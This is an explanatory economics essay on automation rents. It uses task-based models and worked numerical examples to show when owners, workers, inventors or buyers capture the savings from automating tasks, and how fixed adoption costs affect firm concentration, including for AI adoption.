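# Automation Rents and Who Owns Them

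## Tasks, machines and the incomes that automation changes

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that firms previously paid people to do. A firm that automates part of its production stops paying a wage and starts paying for equipment, computing, energy and the work of fitting the new system into the old one. If these cost less than the wage, the firm saves money. An automation rent is the part of that saving that the firm's owners keep after covering every real cost, including a normal return on the capital they use, and after prices have adjusted to competition. The rent may be zero. Its size and who owns it affect whether households that live on wages share in the gains from automation.

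### A production line as a list of tasks

The usual tool here is a task-based model, in which firms make output from many tasks, labour or capital performs each task, and automation moves tasks from labour to capital. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of a car, which somebody has to design, find parts for, assemble and weld. A smaller product makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a workshop builds bicycle frames in four tasks, at these invented costs per frame:

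| Task | Wage cost (w) | Machine cost (c) at first | Machine cost (c) later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting tubes | $8 | $3 | $3 |
| Welding | $20 | no machine can do it | $14 |
| Painting | $10 | $12 | $12 |
| Inspection | $6 | no machine can do it | no machine can do it |

The wage cost w is the hourly wage times the hours the task takes, so a fast worker can cost less than a slower one who is paid less per hour. The machine cost c covers equipment, energy, upkeep, installation and a normal return on the money invested in the machine. A firm minimising its costs gives each task to whichever is cheaper, so the task costs it min(w, c). Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, apply the same rule to many groups of workers at once and break ties in favour of the machine.

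At first, a machine cuts the tubes and people do everything else. A frame costs $3 + $20 + $10 + $6 = $39, and $36 of that is wages. A painting machine exists, but the workshop has no reason to buy it.

In these models, automation happens when capital's productivity in a task rises from zero to a level high enough for c to fall below w. When somebody invents a welding robot, the workshop saves the $20 a frame it paid welders (the gross saving) but pays $14 a frame for the robot (the real automation cost). The cost of a frame therefore falls by $6, to $33.

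The robot has two effects on workers. The displacement effect is the loss of the welding work, which cuts wages per frame from $36 to $16. The productivity effect comes from the lower cost. Cheaper frames sell in larger numbers, which creates more painting and inspection work, and buyers who spend less on a frame have more to spend on other things that people make. The two effects may not cancel out. At unchanged pay rates, the workshop would have to sell 2.25 times as many frames to pay as much in total wages as before.

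The productivity effect depends on the gap between w and c. Restrepo measures the proportional saving on an automated task as

[1 − (w/c)^(λ−1)] / (1 − λ),

where λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the workshop λ is zero, since no amount of extra paint replaces a weld, and the formula reduces to 1 − c/w, or 30 percent. Welding was about 51 percent of the cost of a frame, so the whole frame becomes about 15 percent cheaper. A robot that cost $19 instead of $14 would put exactly as many welders out of work and take only a dollar off the cost. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists who have done most to develop this framework, call technologies of that kind "so-so".

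Across a whole economy, both effects change wages. Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a simple version in which groups of workers never compete for each other's tasks. The percentage change in a group's wage is then the percentage growth of output minus the percentage of the group's tasks lost to machines, all divided by λ, which they take to lie between zero and one. So a group's wage can fall while output grows. In the fuller version, welders who lose their work look for jobs as painters, and part of the loss spreads to workers whose own tasks machines have not taken over.

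Plenty of new technology is not automation in this sense. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, and a faster tube cutter improves a task that capital already performs, but neither moves a task between labour and capital. Technology can also create tasks for people, as radiography did for radiologists. Acemoglu and colleagues insist on these distinctions because the effects on wages differ. New tasks raise labour's share of income, while automation lowers it.

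The basic model makes strong simplifying assumptions. One is that a worker and a machine are perfect substitutes within a task, which Restrepo thinks is reasonable for something as narrow as welding car parts, but less so where customers would prefer to deal with a person. The assumptions about markets matter more for rents. The model assumes that all markets are competitive, that doubling the inputs doubles the output, and that capital is available in any quantity at a constant cost. Rival workshops therefore buy the same robot, the price of a frame drops from $39 to $33, and the owners keep none of the $6, so the automation rent is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that under these conditions the gain goes into wages, which on average rise in proportion to productivity even if the displaced group's wage falls. A lasting rent requires some departure from the basic model, such as a technology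 that rivals cannot copy.

### Where the approach came from

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first model of this type to the economist David Champernowne in 1961. Later work builds on Joseph Zeira's version in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies inventions that let firms make a product with less labour but more capital. Firms adopt such an invention only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile. For example, the workshop has no reason to buy the painting machine while painting by hand costs $10 a frame, but the machine becomes a good purchase if painters' pay rises by more than a fifth.

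Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge two faults in the 1998 model. It predicts that labour's share of income falls to zero in the long run, and that output grows no more than growth in inputs explains. Neither prediction fits the historical record. In 2003 David Autor and colleagues used a model with three tasks to argue that computers replace people in routine work, which a programmer can write down as a series of steps, and help them in work that requires problem-solving. From 2018 Acemoglu and Restrepo added a steady supply of new tasks for people, so that automation could continue indefinitely without reducing labour's share to zero. They later extended the framework to many groups of workers with different skills.

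### Four incomes in one firm's accounts

The workshop's cost sheet covers only wages and machine costs. A real firm's revenue also includes incomes that people group together as "profit", and the firm's own books do not separate them. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) separates them in an example. A firm has a gross value added (roughly, its sales minus what it buys from other firms) of $500,000 a year and pays its employees $360,000. It owns offices worth $880,000 and 100 laptops worth $70,000 in total.

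Because the firm owns its offices and laptops instead of leasing them, its books don't show what a year's use of them costs. Barkai estimates what leasing each asset would cost by multiplying its value by a required rate of return. The rate is 5 percent for the offices, which gives $44,000, and 41 percent for the laptops, which gives $28,700. The laptop rate is so much higher because it has to cover the laptops' loss of value as well as the investors' return. Capital costs total $72,700. Subtracting pay and capital costs from value added leaves $67,300, which Barkai calls pure profit.

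Two further divisions need assumptions that are not in Barkai's example. Suppose investors require 5 percent on either asset and the offices hold their value. Then $47,500 of the capital costs is a return to investors and $25,200 makes good the wear on the laptops. Suppose also that the employees could earn $300,000 between them in their next best jobs. The $500,000 then divides as follows:

| Part of value added | Amount | Who receives it |
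|---|---|---|
| Wages, up to what the workers could earn elsewhere | $300,000 | Employees |
| Worker rent | $60,000 | Employees |
| Depreciation | $25,200 | Nobody; it replaces worn-out equipment |
| Normal return on capital | $47,500 | Whoever financed the assets |
| Pure profit | $67,300 | Owners |

Subtracting pay and depreciation from value added gives an accounting profit of $114,800 before interest and tax. Of this, $47,500 is what the same money would have earned in another use. Productive capital earns such a return even in a perfectly competitive economy, and investors would eventually take their capital elsewhere without it. The remaining $67,300 is pure profit, more than the firm needs to keep its capital in place. Barkai treats pure profit as a sign of market power, the ability to hold prices above cost. The usual measure of market power is the markup, the ratio of price to marginal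 cost (the cost of producing one more unit).

Pure profit is hard to measure because it is whatever remains after everything else is subtracted. If the firm has also built up uncounted capital, such as a product design or software written in-house, part of the $67,300 is a return on that capital. Barkai accepts that adding omitted capital generally raises the measured capital share and lowers the pure profit share.

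An automation rent is the pure profit that comes from automating. Suppose the firm replaces $60,000 of bookkeeping with software whose real cost, including a normal return on capital, is $40,000. If nothing else changes, its pure profit rises by $20,000 to $87,300, and the increase is an automation rent. If the firm had earned the extra $20,000 by raising prices instead, its pure profit would be the same, but the automation rent would be zero. The normal return on the capital invested in the software is not rent either, though it also goes to people with money to invest.

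### Two opposed meanings of "rent"

In economics, a rent is a payment above what is needed to keep a worker, a machine or a piece of land in its present use. Workers and owners can both receive rents, and the literature on automation uses the word for both, which can easily mislead readers.

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) uses "rent" to mean workers' rents, not owners' profits. It writes the wage in a task as a base wage, which the worker could get in a job that pays no rent, multiplied by a wedge of at least 1. In the firm with the laptops, the average wedge is 360/300, or 1.2. Such wedges can come from bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or employers who pay extra to get more effort. Higher pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, or for a scarce skill, does not count as a rent. The "dissipation" in the title is a loss to workers, who move from jobs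 that pay a premium to jobs that do not.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses "automation rents" to mean rents that go to owners. These rents equal the wage value of all the task services used in production, minus the wages firms still pay to people, the resource cost of automating, and any tax on automation. They belong to whoever holds claims on the automating firms. The return on productive capital is a separate item in the model.

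From here on, "rent" on its own means the owners' profit from automating, and "worker rent" means the workers' premium. When a firm automates a job that pays a worker rent, it stops paying that premium along with the rest of the wage, so some of the owners' gain may be money that workers used to receive.

### Income, wealth and who can receive a rent

A rent reaches a household through something the household owns, so the difference between income and wealth matters. *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States* (Kuhn and Ríos-Rull, 2025) defines earnings as the rewards for all kinds of work, including running one's own business. Income is the total of earnings, income from capital and government transfers over a year, before tax. Wealth is the market value, on a given day, of everything a household owns, less its debts.

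A household can have high wealth and low earnings, or the reverse. Kuhn and Ríos-Rull mention retired people with substantial wealth and little or no earnings, and recent graduates with high earnings whose student loans exceed the value of everything they own. A low-wealth household, one with few or no assets, therefore does not always have a low income. Their data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US survey that oversamples wealthy households because a small share of people hold much of the total wealth. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) covers the survey's newest round.

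Bayraktar's budget equation shows why low-wealth households depend on wages. Over a year, a household's wealth changes by

(rate of return × wealth) + labour income + transfers − consumption.

The rate of return combines the return on productive capital with a yield from the automation rents that belong to domestic households. A household with no wealth earns nothing from this return, however high it goes, and has only wages and transfers. If automation rents add one percentage point to the return, a household with $2,000 in wealth gains $20 a year, and one with $2 million gains $20,000. If automation also cuts each household's wages by $1,000 a year, the first is $980 a year worse off and the second is $19,000 better off.

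The equation may make the middle of the distribution look better off than it really is. It assumes that every dollar of wealth carries the same claim on automating firms, but a family whose only wealth is its house has no such claim. The official measure of wealth also leaves out pensions that promise a fixed payment. These pension funds may own shares in automating firms, but retired workers receive the promised sum however those shares perform.

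In the bicycle workshop, who gains from automation depends on who receives the $6 a frame saved by having a robot do the welding. Buyers receive it if the price falls to $33, and the workshop's owners if the price stays at $39. The robot's maker can take it by charging $20 for a service that costs $14 to provide. The painters and inspectors may bargain for some of it, and the government may tax some of it and pass it on. Whatever the owners keep goes to the households that hold the shares, and some of those households may live abroad.

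## When automating a task leaves a lasting profit

Whether owners keep what they save by automating depends mostly on what happens to the product's price, which depends on what their rivals can do. Three versions of one example cover most of the possibilities. A product needs ten tasks, each costing $10 in wages, so a unit costs $100 to make. Then machines become available that can do four of the tasks for $6 each. No task can substitute for another, and the remaining six still need people.

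### The saving on a task

Automating a task saves w and costs c, so the saving is w − c, here $4. If a product has n tasks and a firm automates m of them, its unit cost goes from nw to

(n − m)w + mc = nw − m(w − c),

which in the example is $60 + $24 = $84. The gross saving is $40 a unit, the real automation cost takes $24 of it, and $16 remains.

Restrepo gives a percentage version for task-based models in general. The percentage fall in cost equals labour's share of cost, times the share of labour's tasks that machines take over, times the percentage saving on each of those tasks. Here that is 1 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

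So far the $16 is only a saving. It becomes a rent to the extent that the price falls by less than the cost. For a firm that made no pure profit before automating, the rent per unit is $16 minus the fall in price.

### One firm automates and its rivals cannot

Suppose many firms make the same product, buyers choose whichever is cheapest, and the market is 1,000 units a year. Before automation, competition holds the price at $100 and no firm earns more than a normal return. Then one firm obtains the machines. Its rivals lose money at any price below $100, so it charges $99.99, serves the whole market and keeps almost $16 a unit, or about $16,000 a year.

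It could cut the price further to sell more, but this would raise its profit only if buyers were very responsive to price. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. A monopolist with a unit cost of $84 would charge less than $100 only if the elasticity for the whole market were above 6.25, which would be unusual. At lower elasticities, the rivals' cost sets the price, even though the rivals sell nothing.

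Workers lose $40 a unit in wages. The productivity effect, which would normally offset some of that loss, is weak here because the price has not fallen and the market has not grown. Making the machines creates some work, and the owners will spend some of their $16 on things that people make. But a low-wealth household that depended on those wages gains nothing as a buyer and probably owns none of the firm.

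More than one firm can hold the advantage. If five firms had the machines but could supply only half the market between them, buyers would still need the old producers for the other half, so the price would stay at $100 and all five would keep their $16. If two firms had the machines and either could supply everyone, each would gain by undercutting the other until the price reached $84. The rent lasts as long as some buyers still depend on a producer that pays people for all ten tasks, or the firms with machines avoid competing with each other.

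### Every firm automates

If any firm can buy the machines at $6 a task, a firm that charges more than $84 loses its customers to one that charges slightly less. The price therefore falls by the full $16 and the automation rent is zero, as it was when rival workshops could all buy the same welding robot. The same holds for each automated task in the competitive model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, because the task's price is c.

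The $16 goes to buyers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, point out that lower prices mostly help people who have money to spend, and that targeted public spending might do more for low-skilled workers hurt by an innovation. A household that buys ten units a year saves $160, but a worker who used to do one of the four automated tasks may have lost much more, even if average wages rise.

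Firms have a strong reason to automate even though it brings their owners nothing. A firm that still pays people for all ten tasks has a cost of $100 in a market where the price is $84, so it loses $16 on each sale. The fact that a whole industry is buying machines therefore doesn't show that the industry is earning rents from them.

The profit from automating a task falls to zero only if competition reaches the task itself. In Bayraktar's model, the firm that makes the final good is competitive and earns no pure profit. But it pays the going wage for a task even when a machine does it, so the owners of the automating sector still earn a rent.

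### Firms that already charge a markup

Many firms sell something a little different from what their rivals sell and can charge more than it costs them. In the standard model of this kind of competition, these firms do not keep the saving from automation unless something else changes too.

*The Rise of the Machines* (Hémous and Olsen, 2022) uses that standard model in a theory of growth. Each firm is the only maker of its product, and buyers can substitute imperfectly between products. The elasticity of substitution between products, σ, is also the demand elasticity that each small firm faces. The most profitable price is therefore σ/(σ − 1) times unit cost, whatever the unit cost is. With σ = 5, the price is 1.25 times unit cost, so cost is four fifths of the price and profit is one fifth.

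Before automation, each firm charges $125 and earns $25 a unit, so a firm that sells 1,000 units a year takes in $125,000 and keeps $25,000 as profit. When every firm automates, each charges 1.25 × $84 = $105 and earns $21 a unit. The price falls by $20, more than the $16 fall in cost. If buyers spend the same total as before, each firm now sells about 1,190 units, and its profit is 1,190 × $21, or about $25,000, which is still a fifth of what buyers spend.

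A firm that automates alone does far better. It charges $105 while everyone else charges $125, so its sales rise by a factor of (125/105)⁵, or 2.39. It earns $21 on each of 2,391 units, about $50,200 in all. In general, automating alone multiplies profit by

(old unit cost / new unit cost)^(σ − 1),

which here is (100/84)⁴, or 2.01. Hémous and Olsen derive the equivalent ratio for their economy and show that the advantage grows with the wages of low-skilled workers. The example behaves in the same way. If w rises to $12 while c stays at $6, the two unit costs become $120 and $96, and automating alone multiplies profit by 2.44.

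Between one adopter and all of them, profits look like this (with many small firms and fixed total spending):

| Which firms automate | Yearly profit of a firm that automates | Yearly profit of a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | $50,200 | $25,000 |
| Half the firms | $33,400 | $16,600 |
| All but one | $25,000 | $12,400 |

Average profit stays at $25,000 however many firms automate. The lone adopter's extra $25,200 comes out of its rivals' profits. In a market of a hundred firms, each of the others would lose about $250. As more firms automate, the extra profit from having automated shrinks, but firms still have an incentive to do it, since even the last holdout can double its profit by automating. Eventually every firm automates, and profits are no higher than they were at the start.

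Market power alone, then, does not create an automation rent. These firms earn the same pure profit after automating as they did before. An automation rent arises only if firms have unequal access to the technology or if their markup rises as cost falls. Suppose that all the firms automate but agree to keep the price at $125. The markup rises from 1.25 to about 1.49. Each firm still sells 1,000 units, so its profit rises from $25,000 to $41,000, and the extra $16,000 is an automation rent.

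If the markup is constant and spending is fixed, unequal access moves profit from one firm to another, so a household that owns a small piece of every firm gets the same total as before. A rising markup increases total profit. The lone firm in the market with identical products had both sources of rent, since only it had the machines and its markup rose from 1 to 1.19.

### What the constant-markup result depends on

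Total profit stays the same only if total spending on the industry's product does. If one industry automates and others cannot, its lower prices may attract money that people used to spend elsewhere. With a demand elasticity of 2 for the industry as a whole, the price cut from $125 to $105 raises spending by 19 percent and each firm's profit to about $29,800. The industry is then in roughly the same position as the lone firm. But Restrepo notes that the elasticity for a whole industry can be below one when its product complements those of other industries. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same price cut lowers spending by about 8 percent and each firm's profit to $22,900.

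In Hémous and Olsen's model, total profits across the economy are always 1/σ of output, so they grow when output grows. Owners then gain in real terms, but their share of the value of sales does not rise.

A rise in profit's share of national income does not prove that automation rents exist. In Hémous and Olsen's basic model, machines are an input that firms use up in production, so gross domestic product consists only of wages and profits. In the example, a unit brings $100 in wages and $25 in profit before automation, and $60 in wages and $21 in profit when every firm has automated. Profit's share of the total rises from 20 percent to 26 percent, although no firm earns more profit and there are no automation rents.

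Studies of individual firms can mislead in a similar way. Restrepo's review finds that firms which adopt automation technology tend to increase their sales and employment relative to competitors, as the lone-adopter case predicts. The lone adopter in the example sells so many more units that it pays 43 percent more in total wages, even though machines have taken over four tenths of the tasks. But when all firms automate, each firm's wage bill falls by 29 percent. Restrepo warns against inferring economy-wide effects on workers from comparisons between firms, and the same caution applies to profits. A study that finds adopters earning more than non-adopters may be describing the situation in the middle row of the table, where half of the difference is a loss to the firms that did not adopt.

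There is less evidence on whether automation has raised markups. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016 and found that changes in markups affected the wage structure less than automation and new tasks did. But this finding is about differences in wages between groups of workers. Owners could have gained a lot from higher markups without those differences changing much.

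### Who can hold the exclusive advantage

Korinek and Stiglitz start from the point that a technology is information, which any number of firms can use at once. Nobody can earn a rent from it unless someone can keep others from using it, through secrecy, a patent or a copyright. That someone may be the firm that automates, an outside inventor, or a company that sells the technology.

In Hémous and Olsen's model, the adopting firm keeps the profit from automation. Each firm has permanent rights to its own product and hires skilled workers to find a way to automate its production. Success is random, but hiring more of these workers makes it more likely. Once a firm has automated, it stays automated. Nobody else can make its product, so the firm is both the inventor and the user of the automation.

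An inventor can collect the same rent without making the product, by patenting the machines and licensing them to every producer. Running a machine costs $6 a task, and a producer will pay up to $10 in total, since that is what it pays a worker. If the inventor charges just under $4 a task, each producer's unit cost stays just below $100, and so does the price. The producers earn no rent, and the inventor collects almost $16 a unit. Prices and wages are the same as when one firm had the machines to itself, so the rent is visible only in the inventor's accounts.

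*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) adds patent-holding inventors to a task-based model, in which research shifts between automating existing tasks and creating new ones for people, depending on which is more profitable. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less attractive and new tasks more so. In the example, if displaced workers looking for jobs push w down from $10 to $8, the saving on each automated task halves from $4 to $2. The value of an automation patent therefore depends partly on how much others automate. In Hémous and Olsen's model, by contrast, creating new products makes the next automation more valuable, because new products start out without automation and so raise the demand for labour and hence wages.

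A technology seller, such as an AI model provider, can also hold the advantage and take a share of the profit through the fees it charges firms that adopt the technology.

### Payoff against the cost of inventing

Developing the machines also cost money. Korinek and Stiglitz say that innovators earn rents when their payoffs exceed the cost of innovating, and that this depends on who else could have tried.

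Suppose the exclusive advantage is worth $16,000 a year for five years, or $80,000 in total (ignoring interest), and each attempt to develop the machines costs $20,000. If only one team has the skills, it spends $20,000, receives $80,000 and earns a rent of $60,000. Korinek and Stiglitz call this case restricted entry.

If plenty of teams are equally able, more of them will try. Suppose that exactly one team will succeed and that each has the same chance. If four teams try, each expects to earn a quarter of $80,000, or $20,000, which equals what it spends, so a fifth team stays out. One team ends up $60,000 ahead and the other three lose $20,000 each. The gains and losses cancel out, so the expected rent is zero.

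Anyone who looked only at successful companies would see a $60,000 rent in both cases, because the losers' spending appears in the books of firms that may no longer exist. Korinek and Stiglitz add that payoffs to new technologies seem to be growing more skewed, with a few entrepreneurs earning enormous sums and most earning little. Winners can therefore make large fortunes even when the average rent is zero, and those fortunes still widen inequality.

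Entry will rarely work this neatly. As Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge, people find it hard to judge their chances of success. Too many teams may enter because they are over-optimistic, and some that should have tried may stay out because they lack insurance against failure. Inventors who know they are better than the rest earn a rent even when anyone may enter.

In Hémous and Olsen's model, entry is restricted at the automation stage, where only a product's owner can automate it, and free at another stage. Automation research also has diminishing returns, with a one percent increase in research staff raising the rate of success by κ percent, where κ is less than one. The firm hires researchers until the last one's contribution just covers the wage, so the earlier ones bring in more than they cost. If κ is one half, the expected gain in the firm's value is twice the research bill, so automating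 earns a large rent at this stage.

However, anyone can create a new product by hiring skilled workers to develop it. Entrepreneurs foresee that they may later automate it, and they keep entering until the value of a new product, including that prospect, equals the cost of developing it. In the long run, rising wages make the profits of non-automated firms negligible compared with those of automated ones, so the whole value of a new product comes from the chance of automating it later. The apparent rent from automation therefore repays the cost of creating the product. In this model that cost consists of skilled workers' wages, so skilled workers receive much of what looks like profit from replacing less skilled ones.

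### Is the profit just the price of invention?

People who defend patents would object that very little of this profit is surplus, since nobody would have built the machines without the prospect of it. Korinek and Stiglitz accept much of this, because the surplus is the economic return to innovating and private innovators expect a return. In the race between four teams, the prize pays for the winner's research and for three failed attempts that nobody could have identified as failures beforehand. If a government took half the prize, there would be room for only two teams to break even. One of them would still succeed in this example, but where success is less certain, fewer attempts would mean fewer or later inventions.

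The objection has less force where entry is restricted. The only capable team would go ahead for any payoff above $20,000, so the other $60,000 doesn't affect whether the work gets done. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly doubt that Bill Gates would have innovated or invested much less if the government had announced in advance that it would take half of his returns above $10 billion. In practice, it is hard to tell afterwards whether entry was restricted, when only the winner is still around to examine.

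An innovator's private reward can also differ from what the invention is worth to everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that some of an innovator's return may be profit that other entrepreneurs would otherwise have earned. The extreme case is the lone adopter with a constant markup, which takes all of its extra profit from its rivals, though buyers benefit from its lower price.

Inventions can also be funded without exclusive rights. Governments fund basic research and give away the results, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite the internet as an example. Some companies release software, including AI software, for free, hoping to attract customers or employees. When a technology is free to everyone from the start, producers go straight to the case where every firm automates and the price is $84.

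### Profits that entry removes

Most exclusive advantages end. Patents expire, and rivals hire away the people who know how the machines work or figure it out themselves. In the example, the price drops from $100 to $84 when the five years end. By then the owners have earned $80,000, and after that buyers save $16,000 a year. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gain to pass from owners to buyers quickly where firms compete hard on price. A longer patent delays this and gives inventors more reason to develop machines that replace workers.

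Such profits are not lasting rents, because they exist only until competition has its full effect. They may do no more than cover the cost of the research, but whoever holds the shares during those five years still benefits from them.

Some leads last without a patent. Suppose a second firm could develop its own version of the machines for $20,000. If it entered, the two firms would undercut each other until the price reached $84, and the newcomer would never recover its $20,000. Foreseeing this, it stays out, and the first firm goes on charging nearly $100. Korinek and Stiglitz describe this as a restriction that arises from the structure of the market. The prospect of fierce competition protects the monopoly. If the two firms expected to compete less aggressively and each keep, say, $3 a unit on half the market, the newcomer would earn $1,500 a year and recover its outlay in a little over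 13 years. A patient investor might accept that, and the rent would then shrink but not disappear.

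## Adoption costs, firm size and competition among automating firms

So far, the machine cost c has covered the whole cost of automating, including installation, as a constant amount per unit. But hiring engineers to install a robot costs the same whether the factory makes a hundred units a year or a million. A large producer can therefore profit from a machine on which a small one would lose money. This can give the large firm's owners a rent even when anyone can buy the machine and nobody has a patent or a secret.

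### What a firm pays to automate

The running cost is what a firm pays each time a machine does a task, which is everything in c except installation. From here on, c means only this cost. The total running cost doubles when output doubles, so the saving w − c is the same on every unit.

Each additional task a firm automates costs more to integrate, because firms start with the easiest ones. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the total integration cost as (k/2) × L × α², where L is the firm's number of tasks, α is the fraction it automates, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. The next task then costs kα to integrate. If k = $10 and automating a task saves $4, the firm stops at α = 0.4, where integrating another task would cost as much as it saves. A firm with 1,000 tasks would save $1,600 on the 400 it automates and spend $800 integrating them, so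 integration would take up half of the saving before competition has any effect.

A fixed cost of adoption does not depend on output. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, describe a carmaker that wants to automate welding. Besides buying robots, it has to pay engineers to reorganise the plant, redesign some products and program the robots. It pays for this engineering work once and can reuse the software and plans when it adds robots or factories. To automate a different process, it must pay another fixed cost. They note that for industrial robots, these up-front costs far exceed the price of the robot system.

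### The output at which automation pays

Let F be the fixed cost per year, including a normal return on the money spent. If a firm's price and sales stay the same, automating m tasks pays when its yearly output is above

F / [m(w − c)].

In the ten-task example, machines take over four tasks and save $16 a unit. If F is $8,000, the break-even output is 500 units. A firm that makes 200 units saves $3,200 and ends up $4,800 worse off. A firm that makes 1,000 units saves $16,000, pays $8,000 of it to the people who install the system, and keeps $8,000.

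The large firm earns its $8,000 rent only while the price stays at $100. The price stays there if buyers still need some output from small firms that pay people for all ten tasks. If every firm could grow to 1,000 units, competition would push the price down to $92, which covers the unit cost of $84 plus $8 of fixed cost per unit and leaves no rent. So the rent depends on whatever keeps small firms small, such as weaker management or a product that fewer people want.

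A firm that can win customers by cutting its price needs fewer sales to break even on automation. In the constant-markup market of the previous section, a firm that automated alone doubled its profit of $25 a unit, so any firm that sold more than about 320 units beforehand would recover a fixed cost of $8,000. Once all its rivals have automated, automating adds only half as much to a firm's profit, and the break-even rises to about 640 units. Adoption can therefore stall before small firms automate.

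It can also leave owners worse off. If every firm in that market sold 1,000 units and all of them automated, each would again earn $25,000 but would now pay the $8,000 out of it. A firm that alone chose not to automate would do even worse. In time some firms would probably close, and the rest would recover part of the loss.

### Machines that barely beat people

Suppose now that each task has its own fixed cost of $2,000 a year, and that machines do some tasks more cheaply than others. Each task costs $10 a unit in wages, and the firm's price and sales stay the same:

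| Task | Running cost (c) | Saving (w − c) | Break-even output | Yearly gain to a firm making 2,100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | $4 | $6 | 333 | $10,600 |
| Sorting | $6 | $4 | 500 | $6,400 |
| Labelling | $8 | $2 | 1,000 | $2,200 |
| Billing | $9 | $1 | 2,000 | $100 |

A firm that makes 400 units automates only packing, one that makes 1,200 automates everything except billing, and one that makes 2,100 automates everything. Large firms therefore automate more tasks and are also more likely to automate at all.

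Automating billing is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technology. The largest firm stops paying $21,000 a year in wages for billing, spends $18,900 on running the machines and $2,000 on the fixed cost, and keeps $100. Automating packing removes as much paid work but brings the owners $10,600. The firm automates both because even $100 is a gain. But if the displaced billing clerks owned the entire firm, automating billing would return only $100 of the $21,000 they had lost. Wider share ownership can do little for workers when the technology produces so little rent.

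### Evidence on size and adoption

Hubmer and Restrepo report results from a US Census Bureau survey of 300,000 firms for 2016–2018. Within narrowly defined industries, firms in the top one percent by employment were 1.71 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimate that, among the largest listed manufacturers, a one percent increase in capital raised output by 0.11 percent in the 1970s and by 0.31 percent after 2000. Small manufacturers showed no comparable change.

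Labour's share of income in US manufacturing fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, yet its share at the median firm rose from 71 to 74 percent. If all firms used the same technology, cheaper machines should have lowered labour's share at all of them. A fixed cost of automating helps to explain the difference. In Hubmer and Restrepo's model, large and growing firms respond to cheaper capital by paying to automate more tasks. The median firm can't justify the fixed cost, so it keeps using people and machines together in much the same way. Because its machines have become cheaper, wages make up more of its costs.

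They also consider the possibility that top firms with high markups and low labour shares reach more customers and take sales from the rest. In manufacturing, cheaper capital accounts for most of the fall in labour's share and almost all of the rise in sales concentration (the share of sales that goes to the largest firms). In retail, wider access to customers accounts for 90 percent of the rise in concentration but only 20 percent of the fall in labour's share. Since they find no increase in the overall manufacturing markup, the sector's falling labour share is poor evidence that owners earned larger rents. Much of the share that labour lost may have paid for machines and their integration into production.

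Firooz, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, studied robot use in 12 US manufacturing industries from 2007 to 2018. When log robots per worker was one standard deviation higher, the top 1 percent of firms' share of industry sales was about 5 percentage points higher. To reduce the influence of other causes specific to the US, they also predicted US robot use from earlier robot use in five European countries, which raised the estimate to about 9 points. They found no significant link between robot use and the top firms' share of employment. They do not claim to have shown that robots caused the concentration, because something that affected an industry worldwide could have driven both. The sample of 12 industries is also small.

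Their model assumes a fixed cost that firms pay in every period in which they use robots. In the model, a 40 percent fall in robot prices, as happened between 2002 and 2016, raises the top one percent of firms' share of sales from 26.2 to 27.7 percent, about half of the rise they set out to explain. When they remove the fixed cost, every firm uses robots and cheaper robots have no effect on concentration. When they keep the fixed cost but hold markups constant, the increase in the top firms' share nearly doubles, to 2.85 percentage points. With variable markups, the top firms hold back some output to keep their prices up, so they gain less in sales but earn more on each unit.

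### AI and the turning point in concentration

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from August, applies a similar model to AI. Firms differ in productivity, and each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to use AI. Those that pay can replace some of their ordinary workers with a combination of AI and workers who have AI skills. Only firms above a certain productivity level find the cost worth paying.

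Larger firms charge higher markups because their buyers are less sensitive to price. With the model's parameters, a firm faces a demand elasticity of about 7.21 × q^(−0.24), where q is its output relative to what every firm would make if all were alike. The most profitable markup, calculated from this elasticity as before, is 1.16 for a firm with q = 1, 1.20 for one twice as large and 1.24 for one four times as large. A firm that cuts its costs with AI therefore grows and raises its markup. The model thus has both conditions that can produce an automation rent: unequal use of the technology and markups that rise as costs fall.

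But the extra profit from a higher markup has to cover the fixed cost of adopting AI, and only what is left over is rent. A firm exactly at the productivity threshold raises its markup when it adopts AI, but the extra profit just covers the fixed cost, so its owners gain nothing. Only the owners of firms above the threshold gain.

Cheaper AI has two opposing effects on sales concentration. It lowers costs for the large firms that already use AI, and they take sales from everyone else. It also leads smaller firms to adopt AI, and these win some of the sales back. The first effect is stronger when few firms use AI, because the price is still too high for most small firms, and the second is stronger later. The share of sales going to the top 10 percent of firms peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put US adoption at about 18 percent between November 2025 and January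 2026, so further adoption is expected to reduce concentration.

That forecast depends on a thin margin. The model is calibrated to the 18 percent but produces an adoption rate of only 15.2 percent, which puts the simulated economy almost exactly at its turning point. Estimates of adoption also vary widely. A survey of executives in four countries over the same months found that about 70 percent of firms were using AI. The Census Bureau counts a firm as a user if it uses AI in any part of its business, which could mean a chatbot subscription with a negligible fixed cost.

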